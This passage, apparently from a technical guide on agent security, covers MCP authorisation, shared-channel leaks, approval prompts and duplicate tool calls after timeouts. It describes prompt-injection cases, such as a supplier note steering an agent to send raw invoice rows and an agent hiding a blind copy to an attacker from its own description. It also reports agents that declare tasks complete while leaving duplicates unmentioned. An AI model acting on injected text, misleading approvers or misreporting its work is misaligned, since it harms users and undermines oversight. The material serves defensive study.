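The Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, is a widely used open standard for connecting agents to tools. Its revision of 28 July 2026 requires the agent's software to name the server it wants a token for, and requires each server to check that a token was issued specifically for it. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, says this revision was still current in September. WorkOS also says that the requirement to name the server dates from June 2025, but that many people still omit both steps.

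The Model Context Protocol's scope rules recommend, but do not require, that servers state which scopes a request needs. A draft on the protocol's official site also recommends that agents start with the minimum scopes and request more when a task requires them. This limits the initial token's permissions, but an injected instruction could cause the agent to request more, so the harness should limit which scopes it can request.

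Authorisation is optional in MCP. A team can connect an agent to a server that checks no token without violating the standard, so a reviewer can't work out whose authority an action uses just from knowing that the agent uses MCP. IntuitionLabs notes that many internal deployments leave access control to something outside the protocol.

Even an MCP server that follows the rules depends on the authorisation server to issue the right token. Zuplo, which sells API management software, describes a common failure in which the authorisation server ignores the requested audience and issues a token for itself or another service. A correct MCP server will reject that token. The developer then has to fix the authorisation server, and shouldn't turn off the check to get the agent working.

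### When people share an agent

Suppose the finance manager asks an assistant in a company chat channel why the Leeds office is over budget. The assistant uses the manager's permissions to read a salary review, then posts the explanation to the channel, which has 30 members. The manager was allowed to read the review and the assistant was allowed to post in the channel, but the other 29 members may have learned about their colleagues' pay.

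The permissions of the person asking are therefore not enough to decide what an answer may contain. If R(d) is the set of people who may read document d, an answer based on documents d₁ to dₖ should go only to people in R(d₁) ∩ … ∩ R(dₖ). The harness can enforce this by letting the assistant read only what everyone in the channel may read, or by sending the answer to the manager privately. Someone who joins the channel next month may be able to read old messages, so an answer that passes this check today can later reach someone who isn't allowed to read its sources.

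The restriction can be annoying, because adding an intern to the channel may remove most of what the assistant can use. Private replies are usually a better compromise than a service account that can read everything, which teams may be tempted to use but which makes the leak worse. Saved notes need the same restriction, since a note from the manager's run could otherwise expose the salary review in the intern's run a week later.

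For actions, the harness should use the permissions of the person who made the request, and identify that person from the chat platform, not from a claim in a message such as "I'm the finance manager". Other people's messages in the thread, even colleagues' messages, are sources. The tools also have to keep users apart. Adam and colleagues point out that one tool server may handle requests from several users at once, so a single set of limits for the whole server isn't enough. Each request has to carry its own limits.

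### When one agent calls another

If a support agent can't issue refunds but can ask a refund agent to do so, customers can try to get refunds through the support agent. How much they can get depends on which credentials the refund agent uses. If it uses its own service account for every caller, the support agent effectively has all the refund agent's permissions as well as its own. With delegation, the support agent instead passes on a credential for the customer it is helping, and each handoff can only reduce what the credential permits. If P is the set of actions the customer may take, and T₁ and T₂ are the sets of actions the two agents' tasks need, the second agent can do at most P ∩ T₁ ∩ T₂. A customer who tricks both agents could then at worst get a refund on their own order.

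It is harder to tell whose authority an action uses when the agents belong to different organisations. Tabata (2026) notes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that authorisation relationships in an MCP deployment may cross several systems and organisations. The operator of each authorisation server has to decide whose tokens to trust, and a company can't easily check how carefully a partner narrowed a credential.

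### Giving each tool only what the task needs

Even when the agent's credential is limited, its tools run their own code and may have more access than any one task needs. Adam and colleagues, at Brown University, give the example of a tool called `write_file`, whose description mentions only writing a file but which also sends usage statistics to an outside server. This may be harmless in an open-source project but a leak in a confidential one.

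One prototype sets limits for each tool call. Before the agent runs, a program analyses the tool's code and lists the effects it could have, such as writing files or contacting the network. The tool's developer wraps each of these operations in a small sandbox that can check the actual file or site at the time of the call, and the analysis confirms that the developer hasn't missed any. When the agent proposes a call, software on the user's side compares the tool's list of effects with a policy for the current task, and either refuses the call or sends the tool the limits to enforce.

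Adam and colleagues replayed recorded sessions from three programming scenarios, each with a legitimate version and a harmful one. In the harmful versions, the agent saved a secret key in the wrong folder, used a tool with hidden statistics on confidential code, or published a project that contained a secret key.

| Protection | Legitimate versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
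| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One sandbox with fixed rules | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Analysis and a sandbox for each operation | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The fixed sandbox blocked a settings file change that the user had requested. Code analysis alone couldn't determine which folder a tool would write to, so it blocked every write in that scenario. The combined system could hide the file containing the secret key while the agent published the rest of the project.

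The experiment used only three scenarios and one tool server, so it shows that the idea can work but not how often it would fail in practice. The only drawback Adam and colleagues measured was blocked legitimate actions. They did not measure how much the checks slow the tools down or how much work developers have to do, which could be considerable because every tool's developer has to change their code. The prototype handles tools written in Rust. Many tools use Python or JavaScript, which are harder to analyse, so the system would probably refuse more legitimate calls to those tools. The experiment also assumed that each task already had a correct policy, and writing one is a large part of the problem.

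A team with only a few tools can get some of the benefit more easily by giving each tool its own credential. The supplier lookup tool's credential can read supplier records but not change them, and only the payment tool's credential can make payments. Alhindi's experiment, in which an agent could change the list of payees, shows why these permissions are worth separating.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

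On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and an AI tool inside the company played a part. The FBI has blamed a North Korean group, which North Korea denies, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, summarises the company's own account of 3 November:

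1. In September, a fake employer persuaded an engineer, "Engineer B", to download a coding assignment onto a work computer. It contained malware.
2. On 20 October, the attackers used B's computer to reach an internal AI tool, and used that tool to compromise the computers of two engineers who worked on the company's wallets, A and C.
3. On A's computer they found a token for deploying containers, which are packaged programs that run on a server.
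4. On 29 October, they logged on to C's computer, used A's stolen credentials to deploy a container, and ran a script that began the theft. Five wallets sent 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, to the attackers within four minutes.

Neither Muncaster nor AsiaOne reports which AI tool it was, whose permissions it used or whether the attackers used prompt injection. The permissions matter most for judging what went wrong. If the tool acted with B's permissions, which the attackers already had, it mainly made their work more convenient. If it had its own account with access to other employees' computers, it was a confused deputy and gave the attackers authority that B lacked. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which fits the second explanation, but a careful company might do this in either case.

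Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that this step was the only new one. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal lists the rest as classic techniques, including a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, and says that "none of it required a model". This seems mostly right, although Binance also described the malware as previously unknown and the method of authorising transactions as advanced. No published details describe the model's behaviour, so the theft isn't evidence of how well models resist attack.

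The step that most resembles Hardy's story may not have involved AI. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, reported no evidence that anyone had stolen the wallets' private keys, the secret numbers needed to authorise transfers. The initial investigation suggested that the attackers had instead submitted withdrawals from a service container. If so, they didn't need the keys, because a system with the authority to move the money did so for them.

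A reviewer of an internal AI tool can ask what someone at an employee's keyboard could do with the tool that they couldn't do without it. If that includes running programs on colleagues' computers, the tool needs narrower permissions. The deployment token needs the same scrutiny. A token that could deploy only code reviewed by a colleague would probably have been much less useful to the attackers, even while they controlled A's computer.

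## What does a person's approval cover?

When ordinary code can't tell whether an action is safe, designers usually have the harness ask a person. Meta's Agents Rule of Two calls for this kind of supervision when one session has all three risky properties. An approval is consent to a particular proposed action. It is worth little if the person didn't read the request, or if the agent then takes a different action.

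### Why people approve almost everything

Coding agents provide the best data on approvals because they ask for permission so often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accept 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates alone don't prove that users are careless, since most of the commands were probably harmless.

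In a controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. It replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue, in which people who answer many requests stop reading them. The 5% rate is still worrying, although real owners might do better because the testers weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to promote an automated reviewer that blocked 89% of the same commands.

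Tired users also switch the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt displayed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Approving a routine-looking request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, lets the script do anything.

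Asking people for approval less often doesn't guarantee better decisions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its task. People who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the out-of-scope ones. Another group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules and received 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but they approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about. Eighteen actions may be too few to cause much fatigue, and some people may have welcomed an extra such as a call to confirm a flight. But when the assistant asked this group for permission to read private messages, which the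 task didn't require, 17 of 23 people agreed.

### Which actions to ask about

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which code blocks forbidden actions, runs low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person for approval. It sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. The email assistant could read and draft freely, would have to ask before writing to a new address, and could never create a forwarding rule.

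A sandbox can remove most of the remaining questions. In an illustrative snapshot of agents at work inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox, and the other 720 would have interrupted someone (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

People may also think harder about larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may contain more to object to, but one question about what the agent should do is probably easier to answer well than thirty about single commands. The tool calls that follow an approved plan still need limits, because the agent will read more text before it makes them.

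### What the request should show

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A prompt injection in a supplier's note leads the agent to fill `report.csv` with raw invoice rows. The agent then asks for permission to email the file. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user can't tell from the request that the file contains raw rows.

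They tested four kinds of request on 80 volunteers, each of whom made 12 decisions:

| What the request contained | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact values in the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Those values, the user's original restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
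| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of reorganising those facts is less certain. The adjusted improvement was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Even with the best format, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions.

Suppose the owner of the email assistant wants to send payroll totals to Tom, an accountant. A sound request might look like this:

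```
Action:       Send one email (can't be undone)
To:           tom@fielding.example (first email to this address)
Data leaving: totals.csv, made from payroll.xlsx
              (includes 31 individual salaries)
Prompted by:  your request at 09:12
Also read:    an email from tom@fielding.example
You said:     "Send Tom the totals, not individual salaries"
```

For a payment, the card would also need the amount and currency. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts show whether the user could recover, so the card notes that nobody can undo the action. The card includes the "also read" line because the harness can track which outsiders' text the agent has read, but not which of it influenced the model.

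### Why the agent shouldn't write the request

Code should fill in the card from the tool call and the harness's own records. If the model writes the card, an attacker who has fooled the model can control what the approver reads. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, give the example of an agent that emails a report to the user's boss with a blind copy to an attacker, and leaves the blind copy out of its otherwise accurate description. They tested 15 language models as approvers, and all of them approved the email when shown the agent's description but refused it when shown a card that code had produced from the call.

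Across 23 attacks, the models caught 30% from the agent's descriptions and 98% from the cards. They also refused 16% of the harmless actions shown on the cards, mostly because the test emails contained placeholder text. Kodathala and colleagues tested no people, so these figures don't predict how many attacks a person would catch.

The agent's explanation can mislead an approver even when it appears beside an accurate card. In a simulation, an approver who believed the explanation let 54% of attacks through, the same rate as without an accurate card. Removing the explanation cut this to 5%. Anthropic hides the agent's messages from its automated reviewer so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision.

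Code can also produce a misleading card. The sample card in Google's payment protocol, AP2, shows a name the merchant chooses, but the signed limits apply to the merchant's ID, so two different payees can look identical to the approver.

### Tying the approval to the call

An accurate approval card is still not enough if the agent can change the call after the person approves it. European payment rules address this with "dynamic linking", which ties the code authorising a remote payment to the amount and payee the payer saw. Changing either invalidates the code. A harness can tie approval of any tool call to the details the person saw in the same way.

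Suppose the owner refuses the first email to Tom, and the assistant makes a new file that really does contain only totals:

1. The assistant proposes to send the file to `tom@fielding.example`. The harness puts the call into a standard form, with the full address and the file's contents, and stores it.
2. The harness also records any state that the decision depends on, such as the version of the email tool. It computes a hash, h, of the call and this state together.
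3. Code produces the card from the stored record, and the owner approves it. The approval contains h and an expiry time, and works once.
4. Before sending, the assistant reads an email claiming that Tom has moved to `tom@fielding-accounts.example`. It submits the call with that address.
5. The harness computes the hash again. The result doesn't match h, so the harness refuses the call. Sending to the new address would require a new card and a new approval.

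The harness runs a submitted call c in the current state s only if H(c, s) = h, the approval hasn't expired, and the agent hasn't already used it. For further protection, Kodathala and colleagues' system executes the stored call instead of whatever the agent submits the second time.

The state matters because the recipients can change even when the call doesn't. If the assistant is writing to a mailing list, someone may join after the owner approves, so the hash should cover the list's members. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) points out that a tool update between approval and execution can also change what the call does, because an ordinary MCP call doesn't identify the tool's version.

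*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports 17 fixed security advisories for Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code in which the approval didn't cover what ran. In 12, nothing changed between the approval and the run; one product, for example, hadn't displayed some of a command's arguments. In the other five, something changed after the approval, such as the contents of an approved script.

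Santos-Grueiro also shows why the harness should check the call and the state together. Suppose a support ticket is now at version 8. One approval covers version 7 and is still valid, while another covered version 8 but its owner has withdrawn it. A check for any valid approval passes because of the first, and a check for any approval of version 8 passes because of the second, even though no valid approval covers a change to version 8.

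Developers can't assume that their framework binds an approval to the exact action the person approved. Kodathala and colleagues could measure this binding in eight approval mechanisms. Three passed, one passed partly, and four allowed the action to change after approval. OpenAI's Agents SDK rejects a resumed run if the arguments differ from the approved ones. LangGraph and Agno execute whatever arguments are in the saved state when the run resumes.

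### How far an approval reaches

An approval can cover one call, a class of calls, a session, or every future call. Broader approvals save time but can cover far more than the user realises. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users let the agent run any command beginning with `python`, which amounts to letting it run any program.

Kodathala and colleagues offer a narrower "allow similar" option. It fixes the recipient and every other value except the amount, which has a cap, and free text, which has a maximum length. The approval also has an expiry time, a maximum number of uses and a limit on the total. For example, the owner might allow three more emails to Tom's address today, with no attachments, and should be able to withdraw that permission early. In simulations of one attack based on reusing an approval, the option cut the attack's success rate from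 20% to zero for a fairly attentive approver but raised it from 30% to 70% for a careless one, because a single approval also covered later calls.

The approver should be someone who could authorise the action themselves, and the agent must not be able to answer for them. Kodathala and colleagues recount a red-team exercise in which an agent twice asked for confirmation before a destructive reset, and both times the outsider who had requested the reset confirmed it. A reply in the agent's chat is therefore weak evidence of who approved. *The Ticket That Tells the Agent What to Do* (Stevens, 2026) requires a fresh sign-in and ties each approval to the employee, the task, the support ticket and the exact arguments.

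Another model can take over some of the reviewing. In OpenAI's snapshot, the automated reviewer approved 713 of the 720 actions that left the sandbox. An early version of Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. It usually recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent, for example by treating approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

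If nobody answers, the harness should treat the silence as a refusal. It can hold that one action while the agent does other work, as *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes, and drop the request when it expires. It should also limit how many requests can wait at once. If a person has a 24% chance of approving each unsafe request, the chance that they approve at least one of five is about 75% (1 − 0.76⁵), assuming the decisions are independent. Kodathala and colleagues could measure whether there was a limit in seven agent runtimes, and none had one.

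### Agents that plan to ask less

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, an agent that tries to avoid actions needing approval. It extends FIDES, the Microsoft system that hides untrusted text in variables and checks each call against a policy. FIDES doesn't give the planning model the policy, so the model may read a hidden email it didn't need and then need approval for everything it does afterwards. Prudentia gives its model the policies and the current labels, and requires the model to justify revealing hidden text first.

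A system can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can read it once and mark it as trusted instead of approving ten separate calls. This is convenient, but any malicious instruction the user overlooks becomes trusted too.

On the AgentDojo office tasks with OpenAI's o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals in total across the tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). With o3-mini, it completed 59.1% of tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action. On a second benchmark, which involved posting comments and upvoting, it needed no approvals and no attack succeeded, but those tasks were unusually favourable because the agent never had to read the untrusted posts.

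The security guarantee depends on the user recognising an attack when asked for approval, and the approval studies give good reason to doubt that users will. Prudentia reduces how often the system relies on this. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't replace approvals meant to catch the model's own mistakes.

### People or fixed limits

Fixed limits in code are more reliable than a person's approval when a team can state the limit in advance. A £500 daily cap works as well on the hundredth payment as on the first, whereas people in the studies missed many unsafe actions even when they were shown a detailed request. But a cap could still allow a payment to Marlow that the owner doesn't want to make today, and a list of approved recipients wouldn't have stopped the raw invoice rows from going to the auditor. A person who knows what they asked for might notice both problems.

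In the accounts assistant, code already supplies the account and the amount, so people can focus on new suppliers and changes to bank details. There may be only a few of these each week, which leaves time to check each one. If they approve a forged supplier, the cap still limits the loss.

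## Can a retry make the same effect happen twice?

Suppose the account and amount for the Marlow invoice came from the company's own records, the finance manager approved the payment, and the harness sent the request to the payment service. After thirty seconds without a reply, the harness reports a timeout. If the accounts assistant sends the payment again, Marlow may be paid twice, for a total of £8,160, but if it doesn't, Marlow may get nothing.

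A timeout means only that the caller has stopped waiting. At least three things could have happened:

- The request never reached the service, so no money moved.
- The service made the payment, but its reply got lost on the way back. Engineers call this a lost acknowledgement.
- The request is sitting in a queue, and the service will make the payment in a minute or an hour. This is a late commit.

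The assistant receives the same error in every case. Even a reply from the service doesn't always show whether the request took effect. *Advanced error handling*, a developer guide from the payment company Stripe, warns that a request may have taken effect even if it returned a 500, the code for a general server error.

The safeguards from earlier questions don't help much here, because the second payment, like the first, goes to the right account for the right amount. A cap at the order's unpaid balance doesn't stop it, because the balance stays at £4,080 until someone records the first payment, and nobody knows yet whether that payment went through.

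### Who might repeat the request

The model is the obvious suspect, but other parts of the system can send the same request again without the model's involvement.

| Who repeats it | How it happens | Does the model have any sign of it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model | It gets an error and calls the tool again | Yes |
| The client library | The code that handles the connection resends after a timeout | Usually not |
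| The transport | A message queue delivers one request twice | No, because the reply reports success |
| A restarted workflow | A server crashes and the harness runs the step again | Not if the crash erased the first attempt |
| A second agent | It takes over the task and finds the invoice unpaid | Only if it receives the first agent's records |
| The user | They see no confirmation and ask again | Only if the earlier request is in the context |

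Restarts are easy to overlook because they are meant to make a system more reliable. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, explains in the documentation for its workflow software that an interrupted step runs again by default. Developers can choose a stricter setting, but it applies to each attempt separately, so a retry policy can still run the step more than once.

Agents add a further problem because they may not repeat a request exactly. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent make a bank transfer with a random reference number, then restored the agent to a point saved before the transfer. The bank checked for duplicates by comparing reference numbers. In all 10 restored runs, the agent made up a new number and the bank paid again, while 10 runs without a restore produced no duplicates. The experiment used one mid-sized open model, but any agent that invents its own reference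 numbers could do the same. The team also found reports of repeated calls and similar problems, including resent emails and repeated charges, in 12 agent frameworks, none of which ensured that a tool call took effect only once.

### What agents do after a timeout

The most thorough test of this behaviour is in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, September 2026). Li built LIMBO, a simulated company with six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. The agents had ordinary office tasks, such as charging several customers for an invoice and then notifying the finance team. LIMBO introduced one of twelve kinds of fault, or none, at the service and recorded every effect in a ledger. A double charge counted as a duplicate even if the agent later refunded it.

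Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models from five companies, using a simple agent loop and three commercial harnesses. These are the main results for the simple loop, excluding GPT-4.1, which completed only part of its runs.

| What happened | What the agent received | Duplicates, six frontier models | Duplicates, two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service acted, but its reply got lost | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
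| The service acted, then reported a failure | Server error | 8% | 47% |
| The request took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it | Timeout | 56% | About 70% |
| The transport delivered the request twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

The frontier models handled lost acknowledgements well because they usually made a read-back, a query after a write to check whether it took effect. If the charge was there, they moved on without retrying. When the request had failed, agents were willing to retry, and they finished 99% of the tasks and almost never created a duplicate.

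Checking whether an action went through before retrying it doesn't reliably prevent duplicates when the first attempt commits late. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 had to announce a software release on LinkedIn. The post timed out, so the agent listed the recent posts, didn't find it and posted again. The original then went live as well, and the agent reported the task complete. GPT-6 Astra faced the same fault, asked the on-call operator for help, and the announcement appeared once. Astra had the lowest duplicate rate for late commits, but it was still 25%.

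Some agents waited before resending, but they measured the wait from the timeout, and the message could go out after that. Suppose a Sent folder takes up to two minutes to show a new message. An agent gets a timeout after 30 seconds, waits two minutes and searches the folder at 2:30. If the message went out at 1:30, it may not appear until 3:30. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending created a duplicate.

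Frontier models duplicated more writes when they had a search tool to check with than when they had none. Across the faults that followed a timeout or an error, they duplicated 31% of writes when the search lagged behind events, 28% when it was up to date, and 13% when they had no way to check. Without a search tool, they usually asked the operator, who could see what had happened. A real employee might have no better information than the agent.

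Redelivery is different because the agent receives a normal success message and has no reason to look further. This is why the weak and strong models did about equally badly.

The agent is unlikely to tell users about the duplicates. In Li's main experiment, the agent reported that it had completed the task in 90% of the 1,279 episodes with a duplicate. In 80%, it also listed no action as uncertain.

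LIMBO's services and faults are simulated, so 56% is not an estimate of the share of real timeouts that end in a duplicate. The results are probably too favourable in one respect, because every task ended with a request to do each action exactly once. When Li removed that sentence for six of the models, duplicates from late commits rose from 58% to 71%.

Agents can also fail to retry when they need to. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) recorded what agents did after 310 ambiguous replies. In 63 cases the agent checked the state first, in 12 it retried first, and in 235 it did neither. In 116 of those 235 cases the operation had not taken effect, so the agent probably left the work undone.

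### Why checking first isn't enough

Li proves that checking, however careful, cannot solve the problem of late commits. A payment request that times out at t₀ may never take effect, or it may take effect at t₀ + δ. Reads may lag behind events by up to λ.

Suppose an agent's policy for checking, waiting and retrying always gets Marlow paid within a time T if the original request never takes effect. The agent can only guarantee this by sending the payment again by t₀ + T. Let δ be longer than T + λ. Until the agent sends the second payment, everything it can observe is the same in both worlds. It therefore sends the second payment in the other world too, where the original also goes through.

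The argument applies to any model, however capable, because the information the model needs doesn't exist yet. An agent can avoid the duplicate by leaving the task unfinished and asking for help. If the service guarantees that no request takes effect more than Δ after the timeout, the agent can instead wait, read the state at t₀ + Δ + λ, and retry only if the payment is missing. Li notes that few services publish such a limit.

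An idempotency key is an identifier that the caller sends with a request so that the service carries it out at most once. The caller can then retry without knowing whether the first attempt succeeded. Suppose the assistant sends the Marlow payment with a key K, gets a timeout, and sends it again with K. If the original request arrives first, the service makes the payment, stores K with the result, and returns that result when the retry arrives. If the retry arrives first, the service makes the payment then and ignores the original when it arrives.

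Li's second proof shows that exactly one payment goes through. Every attempt carries K, so the payment can't happen twice, and the assistant keeps sending until the service confirms, so it happens at least once. The proof assumes that the service keeps a record of K throughout and, for a batch, resumes where it stopped. A key also protects against redelivery, but only if the first attempt carries it.

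### Waiting compared with keys

Li measured the downside of waiting before repeating a write. The harness intercepted each repeated write, waited until a set time after the original request, and checked whether the effect was there before letting the repeat through. In one set of tests, the original write always took effect after 90 seconds; in the other, the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours. Success meant that every required effect happened exactly once.

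| Method | Success, 90-second delay | Average time | Success, variable delay | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent decides | 39% | 2.9 min | 34% | 2.8 min |
| Wait 1 minute, then check | 43% | 3.2 min | 42% | 2.9 min |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 6.2 min | 67% | 6.1 min |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | Not tested | – | 84% | 49.9 min |
| The harness adds a key to every write | 93% | 1.5 min | 94% | 1.5 min |

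Waiting is a good solution when the delay is short and known, and it beat keys in the 90-second tests. When the delay is unknown, waiting is slow and still fails fairly often.

In LIMBO's normal setup, only the billing service and one social media platform accepted keys for new charges and posts. Li then added key support to every write that could create a duplicate and described it to the agents. The agents used keys in 98% of episodes without being told to, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

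Most of the remaining duplicates came from agents misusing keys. In 432 cases, agents retried a late commit with its original key, and none produced a duplicate. In another 56 cases, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of these ended in a duplicate, because adding a key to the retry doesn't protect against a request already on its way. Two agents changed the key for the retry, for example by adding `-retry1` to the end, and both created duplicates.

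*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit. Its test services committed a change and then lost the reply. Of the cases they could complete without a fault, two commercial models recovered correctly in 33% when only some of the services honoured keys, and in 97%, with no duplicates, when all of the services did. A service can accept a request with a key and ignore the key, so the reviewer has to check that the particular action supports keys.

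### Automatic retries and safety wrappers

Many client libraries retry failed requests automatically, which is convenient for reads but dangerous for writes without idempotency keys. When Li added up to three automatic retries beneath the agent, the share of episodes in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The library sent the second request before the model received any response, so careful behavior by the model couldn't prevent the duplicate.

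The damage showed up only in the ledger. With automatic retries, the agents still completed practically every task, used fewer tool calls and finished in less than half the time, so a team could easily mistake the retries for an improvement. The reviewer should therefore find out what every library between the model and the service does after a timeout. Automatic retries are fine if the library sends the same key each time, as Stripe's can. Otherwise, the team should turn them off for writes.

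A wrapper around the tool can check the state before allowing a retry. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested one that also attaches keys. At the highest fault level, the wrapper cut the share of runs with a duplicate from 72% to 20% when the agent had to activate a customer account and send one welcome message, and from 76% to 20% when it had to record an invoice.

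These reductions are large, but the comparison overstates the wrapper's benefit because the ordinary agent's prompt instructed it to retry without checking and to leave out keys. The experiment used one small model, two simulated tasks and 25 runs per condition, and two of the six reductions in duplicates were not statistically significant. In a separate test on the customer task, a version that checked but never retried had slightly fewer duplicates than the full wrapper (20% versus 28%), so checking probably accounted for most of the improvement.

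Li tested a similar check-first wrapper on four newer models. It helped the weakest one a little and the other three hardly at all, because they already checked. A more elaborate wrapper, which included an assurance that the harness would verify any repeat before sending it, made GPT-6 Sol less careful. After late commits, Sol asked the operator for help in 3% of cases instead of 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. The wrapper shouldn't have included that assurance, because the harness couldn't detect a request still on its way any better than the model could.

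Two other studies from 2026 had similar findings. In *Did It Happen?*, Sun gave five models identical timeouts whether or not the action had taken effect, across 81 software engineering templates. According to Li, the models retried blindly about half the time when they had no status query or stable key. That is much worse than the frontier models' 0.5% in LIMBO, but most of LIMBO's services gave the agent some way to check.

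Gopnal Swamy's *IdempotencyBench* used scripted agents without a model and concluded that the surrounding software, not the prompt, should prevent duplicates. Scripts can't show how often a real model makes mistakes, but these did show that idempotency keys fail when they change between attempts. Li later observed the same failure with real models.

### How to build a key

Every repeat of one intended payment must carry the same key, and every new intended payment must carry a different one. Mansoor and colleagues use this formula:

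k = hash(agent, action, payload, time bucket)

The payload is the content of the request, and the time bucket is the time rounded to some interval, such as five minutes. Their wrapper calculates k once and reuses it for its own retry, which is safe. The trouble starts when something calculates the key again, such as a restarted run or a model that makes a fresh tool call. The formula then gives these results for Marlow:

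| Situation | Effect on the key | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model changes the payment reference from "Invoice 2071" to "Inv. 2071, chairs" | The payload differs, so the key is new | Marlow may get two payments |
| The retry falls in the next time bucket | The key is new | Marlow may get two payments |
| Another agent takes over the task | The key is new | Marlow may get two payments |
| The company owes £500 for each of two identical deliveries and pays both in one bucket | The key is the same | Marlow gets only one payment |

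No bucket length prevents both duplicate payments and the merging of separate ones. If the first attempt falls at a random point in a bucket of B minutes, a retry d minutes later has a d/B chance of landing in a new bucket, provided d is less than B. With five-minute buckets, a retry after one minute gets a new key 20% of the time. With one-day buckets this almost never happens, but the service will merge any identical payments the company makes that day.

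AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns*, part of its guidance on AI agents, recommends making a key by hashing the workflow's ID, the type of task and the body of the request. It warns against including timestamps or random identifiers created at the time of the retry, which would give the retry a new key. Leaving these out helps, but a reworded request still gets a new key, and two identical payments in one workflow get the same key. Sah and colleagues' benchmark also gives identical calls within one task the same key, on the assumption that they are repeats.

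It is safer to build the key from whatever makes this payment different from every other one. For the accounts assistant, that could be the supplier's ID, the invoice number and, if the company pays in parts, the number of the instalment. The procedure might look like this:

1. Before the first attempt, the harness creates a record of the intended payment, including the key and the full request, and saves it to disk.
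2. It sends the stored request with that key.
3. After a timeout or a restart, it sends the same stored request again and doesn't ask the model to rewrite it.
4. If the model or another agent proposes a payment for the same invoice and instalment, the harness finds the existing record and returns its status.

The amount should not be part of the key. Stripe returns an error if a request reuses a key with different values. If the assistant sends £4,080 and later tries £4,800 for the same instalment, it gets an error instead of making a second payment. The company still has to match each invoice to an order, because if a supplier bills for the same chairs under two invoice numbers, the two payments will have different keys.

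Emails have no invoice number, so the harness can generate a random key when the owner first asks for a message and save that key with the draft. If the owner deliberately asks for the message again, the harness creates a new key. Each step of a multi-step task needs its own key, which code can derive from the task's key. AWS recommends passing these keys to other agents that do part of the work.

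In *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026), each tool's description lists the fields that form its key. The tool's developer therefore chooses the fields, and probably knows better than the model which ones identify an action.

The model shouldn't choose the key for a retry. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a valid key for retrying a timed-out request and also showed them a wrong one. GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 cases when the wrong key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models made no mistakes, but a harness that fills in the key removes this risk for all of them.

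### How long the service remembers the key

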